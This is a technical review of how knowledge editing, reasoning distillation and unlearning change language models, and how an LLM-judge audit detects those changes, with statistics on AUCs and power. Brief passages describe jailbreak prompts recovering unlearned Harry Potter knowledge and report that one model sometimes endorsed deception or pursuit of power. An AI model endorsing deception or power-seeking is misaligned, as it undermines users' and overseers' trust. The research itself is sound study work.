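Edits also leave traces inside a model. Youssef and others used a model's internal activations to tell edited facts from unedited ones. Holmov and colleagues then asked whether edits to quite different facts depend on the same few weights.

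Researchers used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in an edited matrix, where a zero switches the weight off. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to make the model prefer the original answers again, while switching off few weights and otherwise keeping the model's behavior as it was before editing. They then tested the mask on edits it had not been trained on.

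For ROME on GPT-2 XL, a mask that switched off 10% of the weights in the edited matrix reversed 83% of the training edits and 82% of the new ones. Across three models and both editing methods, the masks reversed between 82% and 90% of training edits and between 68% and 82% of new ones. Without a mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases.

A mask cannot contain the original answers to questions that were not in its training data, and it does not restore the old weights. The original answers must therefore have survived somewhere in the model, and the edits suppressed them more than overwrote them. This is less surprising given that ROME adds a small change to one matrix and leaves every other layer unchanged.

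Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the old answer before editing. Attention in later layers then picked up this excess signal, which outweighed the original fact. The edited model gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model had given the original answers 0.045. In Llama 3.2, the excess was modest at the edited layer and appeared mainly in attention several layers later. The mask removed the excess attention in both models.

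When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask switched on during editing, the success rate of new ROME edits fell from 98% to 38%. Their conclusion that edits need this mechanism to work is a little too strong, because more than a third still succeeded without it.

An exaggerated signal could also help explain the Albanian exiles. Holmov and colleagues mention earlier research that linked excess attention in edited models to errors about unrelated facts. But they did not study spillover in freely written text, and their three models did not include the Llama 3 model from the audit.

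### Why distillation shows in almost every answer

With distillation there is no leak to explain, because the training is supposed to change how the model answers. For a question q and the teacher's solution y, the training program adjusts the student's weights to lower this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, q)

The sum runs over every token yₜ of the solution and shrinks as the student assigns each one a higher probability. A token that carries the answer counts no more than one from a phrase like "let me check this". In a long solution, much of the text restates the question, defines terms or checks earlier steps. These habits recur across solutions while the facts change, so training keeps reinforcing them. The student can then apply them to questions on almost any topic.

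Pope and colleagues deleted the reasoning before the comparison, but this removed only the most obvious sign of distillation. A model computes each token from all the text before it, so the reasoning had already shaped the answer. The student had also learned to imitate the final answers in the teacher's solutions.

On the Persona statements about narcissism, the yes-or-no score changed by only 0.04, so the two models were about equally likely to agree with the statements. But the judge told their texts apart with an AUC of 0.90. The original model bluntly endorsed or rejected a statement and added anecdotes or flattery such as "You are the best!" The distilled model defined words like "extraordinary" and worked through the social consequences step by step.

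However, the AUC of 0.90 may overstate this contrast. GPT-5's full hypothesis also mentions the marker that closes the model's reasoning, so some of the reasoning was evidently not deleted. When Pope and colleagues shortened the hypothesis to roughly the contrast described here, its AUC fell to 0.746. The short version also leaves out other clues, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the stray markers. Even at 0.746, the difference between the models is easy to detect.

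The distilled model's manner was also recognisable well beyond the prompts on which GPT-5 first noticed it. One Persona hypothesis contrasted the original model's stray stories and contradictory claims with the distilled model's step-by-step analysis and mentions of its limits as an AI. The hypothesis had an AUC of 0.919 on its own group of prompts and 0.952 on others. But the description of the exiled entertainers was of little use outside its own group.

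According to GPT-5's summary, the distilled model also stayed on topic and favoured honesty and human supervision, while the original sometimes endorsed deception or the pursuit of power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the distilled model inherited these attitudes from its teacher, which had been trained with human feedback. Some of the difference probably comes instead from the ordinary assistant training included in the distillation.

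Another theme is harder to explain that way. In six Persona contexts, GPT-5 identified Chinese political language, such as the "Chinese Dream", in the distilled model's responses. The student was an American Llama model, and the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company. Like the edited model's mentions of Albania, this language was unprompted and has an obvious source in the intervention.

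### Traces of the teacher

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a distilled model's writing comes from its teacher. They had three distilled models answer competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They then computed each sentence's probability under the distilled model, the teacher and the student before distillation.

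Liu and colleagues attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher gave it a clearly higher probability than the original student did, and to the student in the reverse case. They called a sentence "boosted" if the teacher and the original student roughly agreed on its probability but the distilled model gave it a different one, usually higher, because distillation had strengthened a habit that the student already had. If all three models roughly agreed, they counted the sentence as shared.

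Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where a distilled model tends to analyse the question and plan its approach. They were also more common in correct answers. Boosted sentences were less reliably useful, and in the two smaller DeepSeek models they were more common in wrong answers.

So distillation adds the teacher's habits to a model's writing and makes some of the student's own habits more frequent, and a judge could notice either change. But the 70% figure doesn't apply directly to the audit, because Liu and colleagues included the reasoning in their analysis and didn't test questions about personality or popular misconceptions.

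Distillation can also leave traces of the individual questions used in training. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, looked for these traces because a model trained on a benchmark's questions will get a misleadingly high score on it. They distilled models on part of a question set, held back the rest, and tried to identify the training questions using only the models' answers.

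The method uses the probabilities that a distilled model assigns to the tokens it generates. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer questions by always choosing the most probable next token. That token's probability was more often close to 1 when the question came from the model's training data. For each of the first 300 tokens, they took the probability p, computed (1 − p)^0.6 and averaged the results. A probability of 0.99 gives a value of about 0.06, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.66, so a low average suggests that the model was trained on the question.

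This score separated training questions from held-back ones with an AUC of 0.918 for a Qwen2.5 student with 32 billion weights. That was the best result among the nine main combinations of model size and question set, and the worst was 0.562. In the best case, the method could identify 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Methods based on the probability of the question's own words did little better than guessing.

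These AUCs compare questions within one model, while the audit's AUCs compare texts from two models, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Memory of particular training questions also does not explain why the distilled model was recognisable on hundreds of prompts about personality. But that memory gives investigators another way to find traces of distillation if the model's token probabilities are available.

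### Material that appears unasked

Editing and distillation work very differently, but both can make a model add content that the prompt didn't request. Edited models mentioned Albania and the USSR in biographies of actors, and distilled models added definitions, step-by-step analysis and reminders that the writer was an AI. GPT-5 could notice these patterns in a small batch of answers, and once it had described them, the judge could use a single instance in a new text as evidence.

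This explanation fits the examples well, but Pope and colleagues did not test it separately. They compared finished models and never varied what an intervention added. General damage could explain some of the edited model's odd behaviour, including the questionnaires, and ordinary assistant training could explain some of the distilled model's.

Researchers could test the explanation for editing with little effort by repeating the ten edits with Lima in place of Tirana and Bolivia in place of Tajikistan. If the explanation is right, the Soviet dissidents should disappear from the entertainers' biographies and something South American should replace them. If the judge could still recognise the edited model just as easily without any South American content, general damage would be the better explanation. For distillation, researchers could train the same base Llama on an equal amount of ordinary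 assistant answers, written without step-by-step reasoning, and see how many of the differences remain.

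## Why does unlearning leave so little to see on unrelated prompts?

Unlearning should only remove something from a model's writing, whereas editing and distillation both add something. Eldan and Russinovich designed their unlearning method so that whatever replaced the removed material would look ordinary. That design explains a good part of the audit's near-null result.

### Building the Harry Potter model

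The method starts from the token that a model never trained on the books would have predicted next. Eldan and Russinovich call this the generic prediction. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

For the first estimate, they trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books and on synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them, about 3 million tokens in all. This "reinforced" model turned to Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. Given only "His best friends were", it continued with Ron and Hermione. A token that became more likely in the reinforced model probably has something to do with the books, so the formula penalises it:

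v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a token loses points only if the extra training raised its score. The penalty is that increase multiplied by the constant α, which they set to 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 12 and "Tom" at 9, and the reinforced model scores them at 13 and 8. Ron's generic score is 12 − 5 × 1 = 7 and Tom's stays at 9, so "Tom" becomes the prediction.

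This fails when the original model already gives "Ron" a score near the maximum, because the score can barely rise. It also fails if the reinforced model shifts toward "Hermione", because "Ron" is then not penalized. So for the second estimate, GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, each with a generic substitute, such as Mystic Academy for Hogwarts and Skyball for Quidditch. The software swapped in the substitutes, ran the original Llama 2 on the altered passages and used its scores as the baseline in the formula.

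The substitutions would also teach the model to change a character's name partway through a passage. For example, it would learn to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich therefore left repeat appearances of a substituted term out of the training.

The result was the real text of the books with a label for each token. In a passage where the characters "directed their wands" into every nook, the label for "wands" was "gaze". But most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot, and for those the label was usually what Llama 2 would have predicted anyway. The last step was to train the original model to produce these labels.

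They measured the result by giving the model 300 prompts based on passages from the books and scoring how much knowledge of the books its completions revealed. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 in the first 20 steps and to 0.007 by step 120. A second version, which adds up the probability of telltale next words, fell from 0.244 to 0.006. The model still leaked a few details, such as when it was asked for famous fictional schools and listed Hogwarts, which it attributed to a nonexistent series called "Harry Hex".

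Combining the two estimates also limited the damage elsewhere. Eldan and Russinovich could reach the same familiarity score with the substitutions alone, but accuracy on a set of easy science questions then fell from 0.744 to 0.70, while the full method lowered it to 0.724. They released the model and invited others to find what they had missed.

### Later tests of the same model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The unlearned model held up fairly well on the familiarity score. It scored 77% below the original Llama 2 and stayed below it in Spanish and Russian, under two jailbreak prompts (wordings meant to get around a model's training), and with a plot summary in the prompt. The jailbreaks and summaries raised its score somewhat. But training it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of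 the series' length, brought its score close to the original's.

On trivia about the books, however, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when questions asked for short answers, and only a little worse when they offered two options. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score makes this method look more effective than it is. A high score requires writing words like "Gryffindor", which the training discouraged, whereas choosing between A and B does not. They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from each model's internal activity. For easy questions, these worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original.

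In another test, from *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), an unlearned model gave Harry Potter facts when simply asked in Russian.

These findings suggest a more mundane explanation for the audit's near-null result. A model that answers trivia as well as before may have changed much less than the lack of Hogwarts in its stories suggests, and a small change leaves little to detect on any prompt.

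### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Other methods need no list of substitute names. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the text to be forgotten (the forget set). It lowers this loss:

L_GA = average of log π_θ(y|x)

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Negative Preference Optimization* using TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent soon reduced the model's general abilities to almost nothing and it wrote gibberish, so the damage was obvious without an audit.

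Their own method, NPO, compares the current probability with the one under the original model, π_ref:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. For each answer, an NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight, 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is the ratio of the two probabilities. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once an answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The steps therefore become smaller for answers that the model has already stopped giving. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, versions of NPO were the first methods to give reasonable results when the model had to forget at least half the authors.

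RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, came out of work on dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, together with an early version of the method. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used. NPO works on the probabilities of a model's answers, whereas RMU works on its internal activity. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives a loss with two parts, which in slightly simplified notation is:

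L_RMU = average over forget text of ‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖² + λ × average over retain text of ‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖²

M_θ(t) is the changed model's activity at a chosen layer when it processes token t, and M_ref(t) is the original model's. The vector u points in a random direction, picked once at the start, and c sets its length. The first part pulls the activity for every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little usable information. According to the same paper, once a hazardous concept comes up, the activity stays distorted for the rest of the prompt.

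Neither the NPO loss nor the RMU loss includes a plausible replacement for the missing answer, so models trained with them may look much odder on target prompts than the Harry Potter model, which substitutes the names Sarah and Emily.

### Training a model to match its original

The second part of the RMU loss, the retain term, is computed on ordinary text that the unlearning should not affect. It is zero only if the changed model's activations on that text are identical to the original's.

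Researchers often add a retain term to NPO and gradient ascent too. One kind rewards the model for predicting the retained text correctly, so the model can drift from the original as long as it still predicts that text well. Another kind penalises any difference between the model's next-token probabilities and the original's. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses two versions of the second kind, one based on the squared difference between log-probabilities and one on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

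If such a penalty reached zero on some type of text, the two models would write it with the same probabilities, and even a perfect judge would have an AUC of 0.5. So when a model trained this way is hard to recognise on unrelated prompts, that is partly because it was trained to be. The result is still useful, since a clumsy method would fail this test, but it is no evidence about the forget half of the loss.

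In practice, the penalty never quite reaches zero, and it applies only to the retain texts the developers chose. Trained classifiers can detect traces of both NPO and RMU.

The Harry Potter method has no explicit retain term, so such a term cannot directly explain the audit's result. However, the method's labels have a partly similar effect because they came from Llama 2's own predictions. Where the books' special vocabulary was not involved, training mostly reinforced the model's existing behavior. Eldan and Russinovich also stopped training early, before the model could drift much.

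### Why an absence is hard to see

Suppose a judge looks for a single sign, such as any mention of Harry Potter, and gives a text a high score if the sign is there and a low score if it is not. If the sign appears in a share p of the original model's texts and a share q of the changed model's, then:

AUC = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

Unlearning can at most reduce q to zero, so the AUC cannot exceed 0.5 + p/2, a limit set by how often the original model mentioned the subject. If it mentioned Harry Potter in one answer out of 200, the AUC would be 0.5025 even after flawless unlearning. The lowest AUC of any validated hypothesis for this model on BOLD was 0.569. To reach that, the original would have had to mention Harry Potter in about one answer in seven, which is unlikely on prompts about kindness or watermelon seeds. On prompts about Hogwarts, p would be close to 1, so the absence of Harry Potter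 would be obvious.

Unlike a missing fact, which shows only where the original model would have used it, a stray addition can turn up anywhere. The original Llama 3 presumably almost never mentioned Albania in an actor's biography. If the edited model did so in three biographies out of ten, a judge looking only for Albania would have an AUC of about 0.65, by the same formula with p and q swapped.

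The limit applies only to the missing knowledge. Unlearning can have other effects that make a model easy to recognise, such as the gibberish from gradient ascent.

### The exception: sentences about people and institutions

On BOLD, Pope and colleagues found vaguer and less accurate completions. They also found that the unlearned model sometimes left a blank where a sentence called for a fact, or asked the user to supply the missing words.

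The clearest case involved sentences about religious denominations. The original model wrote that the Churches of Christ took their name in 1906 and had 1.5 million adherents in 2000. The unlearned model tended to give generic or incorrect completions, such as one that described liturgical gloves as part of Buddhism. GPT-5 also marked it down for calling Daniel DiNardo a cardinal instead of an archbishop, but he was both. In another group of prompts, the unlearned model wrote that Gregory Peck wore a chicken costume. The original model also made up facts, such as a film role for the actor Jim Ishida, so the two models differed only in degree.

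The effect is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. When Pope and colleagues shortened the hypothesis about denominations to its main point, that one model gives concrete facts and the other gives incomplete or generic answers, its AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.570. They also repeated the audit with other judges. Across all three prompt banks, Qwen had validated ten hypotheses for the unlearned model, but a Gemini model validated one and GPT-5-nano validated two. Both judges also validated far fewer hypotheses than Qwen for the edited model, so they may have been too weak to detect a small difference.

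Pope and colleagues suggest that the unlearning made the model less confident in facts about named people and things in general. This fits the method well, because the training repeatedly gave the model a passage full of names and rewarded it for predicting a generic next word instead of a specific one. BOLD's openings, such as "John Zaremba was an American actor most", also start from a name and need a specific continuation. The Persona statements rarely do, which would explain why the change in the same model went undetected there. But any extra training might make a model a little vaguer, and there is no comparison with a Llama 2 trained for equally long on some other novel with no attempt at unlearning.

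Lynch and colleagues had already found stronger side effects on subjects closer to the target. They wrote roughly 50 prompts on each of five related subjects to measure the model's familiarity with them. Familiarity fell for four of the five, with significant losses for English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The films arguably belong to the target, and Eldan and Russinovich had warned that the model might forget other material about the books, but the loss for English mythology is harder to justify as part of removing the target. Together, the two studies suggest that the damage is clear in neighbouring subjects, slight in biographies and encyclopedia facts, and undetectable in statements about personality.

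### Does the method or the goal decide?

The audit's editing and unlearning cases differed in both method and goal. To find out which difference matters, we need studies that hold one of them fixed.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, argue that editing and unlearning solve the same problem. Both look for new weights that minimise

L_task + λ₁ × L_pres + λ₂ × R

where L_task measures how far the model is from the wanted answers on the target, L_pres how far it has moved on everything else, and R the size of the change to the weights. In this scheme, the two differ only in the wanted answer. For editing, it is a new fact, and for unlearning, it is something neutral.

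In their experiments, however, they had the unlearning method replace the old fact with a new one, just as the editing method does. Because both methods had nearly the same goal, the study is useful for comparing them but is a poor test of forgetting. They mainly compared AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, with an unlearning method called ReLearn. In open-ended answers, editing altered related facts that it should have left alone at a rate of 35%, against 15% for unlearning. Unlearning more often failed to remove the old fact (35% against 20%). So the effects of editing spread further even though the goals were so similar. The paper contradicts itself on whether this happens more with broad concepts or with details, so only the overall contrast is of much use.

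Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, compared different methods of making a model forget. To unlearn with an editing method, they set the new answer to some version of "I don't know". The table gives results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B after attempts to make it forget 40 facts about the world. The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answer, and the model scored 0.82 before any unlearning.

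| Method | Type | Facts to forget (lower is better) | Other facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for departing from the original model | Unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, with a reward for predicting retained text | Unlearning | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| ROME | Editing | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| AlphaEdit | Editing | 0.08 | 0.69 |
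| WISE | Editing | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | Editing | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Methods with the same goal scored from 0.00 to 0.82 on other facts. Both extremes are failures, since gradient ascent wrecked the model and GRACE hardly made it forget. The second row also shows that adding a retain term doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other knowledge. Because the loss for gradient ascent has no lower limit, it can outweigh any penalty for drifting. On a different dataset, of invented contracts, gradient ascent with a retain term left most of the target knowledge in place (0.82, down from 1.00).

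The ROME row is the most informative because ROME is also the method behind the audit's edited model. That model still worked after ten ROME edits, though it tended to mention Albanian exiles. Forty edits aimed at forgetting left Llama 2 unable to answer almost anything, so the goal of forgetting does not by itself limit a change's effect on unrelated prompts. The main problem seems to have been the number of edits. When Li and colleagues merged several questions into one edit with a single shared refusal, ROME worked well and beat all the unlearning methods they tried. AlphaEdit worked without merging, probably because it restricts its changes to directions that should leave the model's other knowledge intact, which serves the same purpose as a retain term.

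These scores measure damage on set questions about similar facts, so a model could keep its score of 0.69 and still have an odd new habit in its free writing. Nobody has yet run an audit like that of Pope and colleagues on these models. The evidence so far suggests that the unlearning method is the main influence on unrelated prompts. The missing knowledge itself can have only a limited effect there, and the method determines what else changes. Gradient ascent and the Harry Potter training both aim to make a model forget, but gradient ascent can reduce a model to gibberish, while the Harry Potter training left its model slightly vague about churches and actors.

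## How small a difference could the audit have missed?

On BOLD, the audit found the unlearned model slightly vaguer about churches and actors. It found no difference on the Persona statements, but how much that means depends on how small a difference the test could have detected. Both results concern the side effects of unlearning, not whether the model still knows about Harry Potter.

### The noise in an AUC

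If two models write identically, a judge's AUC will still rarely be exactly 0.5. Its typical distance from 0.5, called the standard error, is about

1 / √(3N)

where N is the number of texts the judge scores, half of them from each model. Four times as many texts therefore halve the error. The last column of the table gives the AUC that a hypothesis needs if it is the only one of the 135 on Persona to pass. Its p-value must then be below 0.05/135, or about 0.00037, which takes an AUC about 3.4 standard errors above 0.5.

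| Intervention | Texts per hypothesis (N) | Standard error | AUC needed to pass alone on Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 0.053 | 0.679 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 0.041 | 0.638 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0.029 | 0.598 |

So the unlearned model had the most sensitive test of the three.

A hypothesis needs a lower AUC to pass when several pass together, because the Benjamini–Hochberg correction then loosens its p-value thresholds. The AUC needed was 0.593 for the weakest of the distilled model's 108 validated Persona hypotheses, which is also the lowest AUC that Pope and colleagues report. It was about 0.567 for the tenth of the unlearned model's hypotheses on BOLD, where the lowest AUC that passed was 0.569.

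As a result, a Persona hypothesis with an AUC of 0.595 would have counted as a finding for the distilled model but not for the unlearned one, even though the unlearned model had more than three times as many texts behind each hypothesis.

### From AUC to affected answers

An AUC of 0.55 is hard to picture, but the earlier formula for a judge that looks for a single sign can turn it into a share of answers. If a share p of the changed model's answers carries a mark that the judge always recognises, the original never produces the mark and the other answers are alike, the formula becomes:

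AUC = 0.5 + p/2

The validated BOLD hypotheses for the unlearned model had a mean AUC of 0.588, which corresponds to a mark in about 18% of its answers. A mark in 5% of answers gives an AUC of only 0.525.

If each model has its own mark, the marks need to appear in only 9% of each model's answers to give the same AUC of about 0.588. This matches the upper limit for any detector. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives that limit as 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, where TV (total variation) is the share of one model's output that does not overlap with the other's. When only one model has a mark, even a perfect detector cannot exceed 0.5 + TV/2.

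The next table uses the version with one mark and shows how likely the audit was to validate a hypothesis about the unlearned model with 400 texts, and how many texts it would have needed for an 80% chance of doing so. "Strict" means passing alone on Persona, and "lenient" means passing a single test at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

| Answers with the mark | True AUC | Chance of passing, strict | Chance of passing, lenient | Texts for 80%, strict | Texts for 80%, lenient |
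|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.525 | 0.6% | 22% | 9,500 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 5% | 53% | 2,370 | 825 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 53% | 97% | 590 | 210 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 97% | over 99% | 260 | 90 |

If unlearning had changed one in ten answers on a single Persona trait, the audit would have missed the change 19 times out of 20. It would have caught a change to one in five answers about half the time.

These figures assume that the judge's scores for unmarked texts vary at random, and this variation is the main reason the audit could miss a small difference. If 10 of the changed model's 200 texts carried a mark and none of the original's did, counting the marks would be enough to detect the difference, because all ten would fall among the changed model's texts by chance only about once in a thousand times. A judge that gave every unmarked text the same score would do nearly as well. But the audit's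 judge rates each text against a description that often combines several claims, so ten clear cases can be hard to detect among 390 unclear ones.

The same noise inflates the measured AUCs of weak hypotheses that pass. A hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.55 can pass alone on Persona only if chance raises its measured AUC to almost 0.60. The mean AUC of 0.588 on BOLD covers only hypotheses that passed, so both it and the 18% figure are probably somewhat too high.

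### Broad and narrow differences

The table treats each hypothesis separately, but the audit tested 135 of them on Persona in each of three runs, which makes a side effect spread across many subjects much easier to detect. If all 135 hypotheses had a true AUC of 0.55, about 48 would pass in a typical run. None passed for the unlearned model in any run, so a small change across many subjects that GPT-5 was able to describe is very unlikely.

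The average AUC supports the same conclusion. Each AUC has a standard error of 0.029, but the errors largely cancel in an average of 135, which has a standard error of about 0.0025. The reported average was 0.50, so even allowing for rounding, the true average was probably no higher than about 0.51.

The audit could easily have missed an effect confined to a few traits. If ten of the 135 contexts had a true AUC of 0.55, all three runs would find nothing about one time in five. If a single context had a true AUC of 0.60, all three would miss it about one time in ten. The null result on Persona is therefore good evidence against a general change in personality, but weak evidence against a change on one political subject, for example.

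### Differences lost before the test

The judge looks for the differences GPT-5 has described, and GPT-5 is given only 20 answers from each model in each context. If a mark appears in 5% of the changed model's answers, the chance that none of the 20 contains it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the chance that exactly one does is about 0.38. GPT-5 might reasonably ignore a single odd answer when asked to describe a general difference.

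Pope and colleagues saw little systematic effect from showing GPT-5 more answers per model on Persona. For the edited model, 19 hypotheses passed with 10 answers, 9 with 20 and 16 with 30. They give no detailed figures for the unlearned model but say it never had more than one validated hypothesis in any setting. This fits the power calculation, because even a correct description of a 5% effect would almost certainly fail the test that follows.

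The one-sided test also discards hypotheses that describe a difference in the wrong direction, which may have happened with the unlearned model on TruthfulQA. Its mean AUC there was 0.47, which is about four standard errors below chance (0.5) for a single run of 15 hypotheses, using the standard error formula.

The formula may overstate the precision here. It assumes that all the texts are independent, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so Pope and colleagues had the models answer each one between 20 and 100 times. With 400 texts, a two-sided test would raise the AUC a hypothesis needs to pass alone on Persona only slightly, from 0.598 to about 0.603, and would also accept any AUC below 0.397. A hypothesis with an AUC that low would be good evidence that the models differ, even though it describes them poorly.

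### AUC as a lower bound

An AUC in the audit depends on both the description and the judge. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, explain that the best possible score for a text is the likelihood ratio, the probability that one source would produce the text divided by the probability that the other would. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other way of scoring texts can have a higher AUC. A judge with a poor description may fall far short of this. If its AUC is 0.6, the best possible AUC is at least 0.6, apart from sampling error, but an AUC of 0.5 sets no upper limit on how different the models are.

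The judge's errors can hide a difference between two models but cannot create one, because the judge scores each text without being told which model wrote it. If two models write identically, even a bad or prejudiced judge will average 0.5. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes the same point about detectors of AI-written text, where a cruder score may lose separation but cannot create it.

Schnell also points out that a longer text cannot make the best possible detector worse, because the detector can always ignore the extra words. The audit's answers stopped after 112 tokens, so it could have missed a model's tendency to contradict itself or wander off the subject later.

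Random sampling adds more noise. Pope and colleagues used a temperature of 1, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities but leaving out the least likely tokens, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. This is a sensible way to compare what users might see, but a small shift in the probabilities only slightly changes how often certain words appear, and the judge needs many texts to detect it.

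Other tests suggest that such shifts are common after any training. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared models by how often their answers had the same token in the same position, without using a description or a judge. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on code, then asked it and the original to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts for up to 50 tokens. After 42 training steps, the test already distinguished the two more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may matter for unlearning and model editing, because it seems hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text.

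The Harry Potter model went through 120 steps. The training differed, so the comparison is loose, but the unlearned model's answers to unrelated prompts probably differed statistically from the original's in ways that GPT-5 did not describe or the judge could not use. A classifier trained directly on examples from the two models does not need a description, so it may detect such changes.

Token probabilities show even more than the text does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made 58 altered versions of each of five models, some changed by only a single training step. They sent each model the one-letter prompt "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the answer. From ten such requests to each of the two models, their test separated altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915. The test by Gao and colleagues, which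 reads only the text, had an AUC of 0.670 on the same models. (These AUCs measure how well a test recognises that a model has changed, so they are not comparable with the audit's.)

The audit detects considerably fewer differences than the models' outputs contain, but that does not make its approach a mistake. Pope and colleagues were looking for differences that a person could read about and care about. A shift in the probability of one token after the letter "x" may matter to no one, and the test that detects it cannot describe what changed.

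### Other judges

The table compares the audit's judge, Qwen, with the two that Pope and colleagues tried in its place. It gives the mean AUC over all hypotheses, averaged across the three prompt banks.

| Judge | Reasoning distillation | Knowledge editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (main audit) | 0.675 | 0.627 | 0.502 |
| Gemini | 0.677 | 0.567 | 0.480 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.636 | 0.585 | 0.490 |

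The order of the interventions is the same for all three, and the unlearned model stays near chance. The edited model's result is much less stable. With Gemini as the judge, its average number of validated hypotheses per bank fell from 29 to 14.

On Persona, Gemini's mean AUCs across six versions of the procedure were between 0.52 and 0.54 for the edited model, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 for the distilled one. Anyone who had run only that experiment would have reported that knowledge editing, like unlearning, left a model's answers about its personality almost unchanged. The distilled model can fairly be called "readily detected" with any of the judges, but the edited model on Persona can be only with the right judge.

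The same comparison makes the unlearned model's near-null result less secure. On BOLD, Qwen had higher AUCs for this model than either of the other judges on the same hypotheses, and the pattern was far too consistent to be chance. No judge could have a steady advantage if the texts being compared did not differ, so Qwen was probably using real differences that the other two missed. A better judge than Qwen might find more. Pope and colleagues chose Qwen partly for its price, and they used GPT-5 to write the hypotheses but never as a judge.

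LLM judges are reasonably reliable when a property is obvious. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on a scale from 1 to 7 and found that most models' ratings were close enough to human ratings for practical use. But the differences in question here are small, and the paper also found that a judge's design can affect the results.

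Scoring more texts does not make up for a weak judge. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example where a new version of a system passes a test 2 percentage points more often than the old one. If the judge recognises the new version's good answers 3 points less often, the measured result is a loss of a quarter of a point, and more data will only make that wrong figure more precise. The figure of 2,370 texts therefore assumes that the judge and the description together have a true AUC of 0.55, because if their AUC is 0.50, no number of texts will help.

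A vote among several judges may help less than it seems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote was less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

A weak test can easily miss a difference. To show that a difference is small, researchers have to reverse the usual procedure, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains. They choose a margin before the experiment, start by assuming that the difference is at least that large, and claim equivalence only if the data rule out a difference of that size in either direction.

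*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. It uses a margin of 2 percentage points of accuracy unless a claim includes its own. If the test had too few questions to support the claim, the paper labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion", which does not mean that the claim is false.

Pope and colleagues did not set a margin, but we can work out what their data would support. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the tightest bound that the data allow, which for an AUC above 0.5 is:

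margin = measured AUC − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

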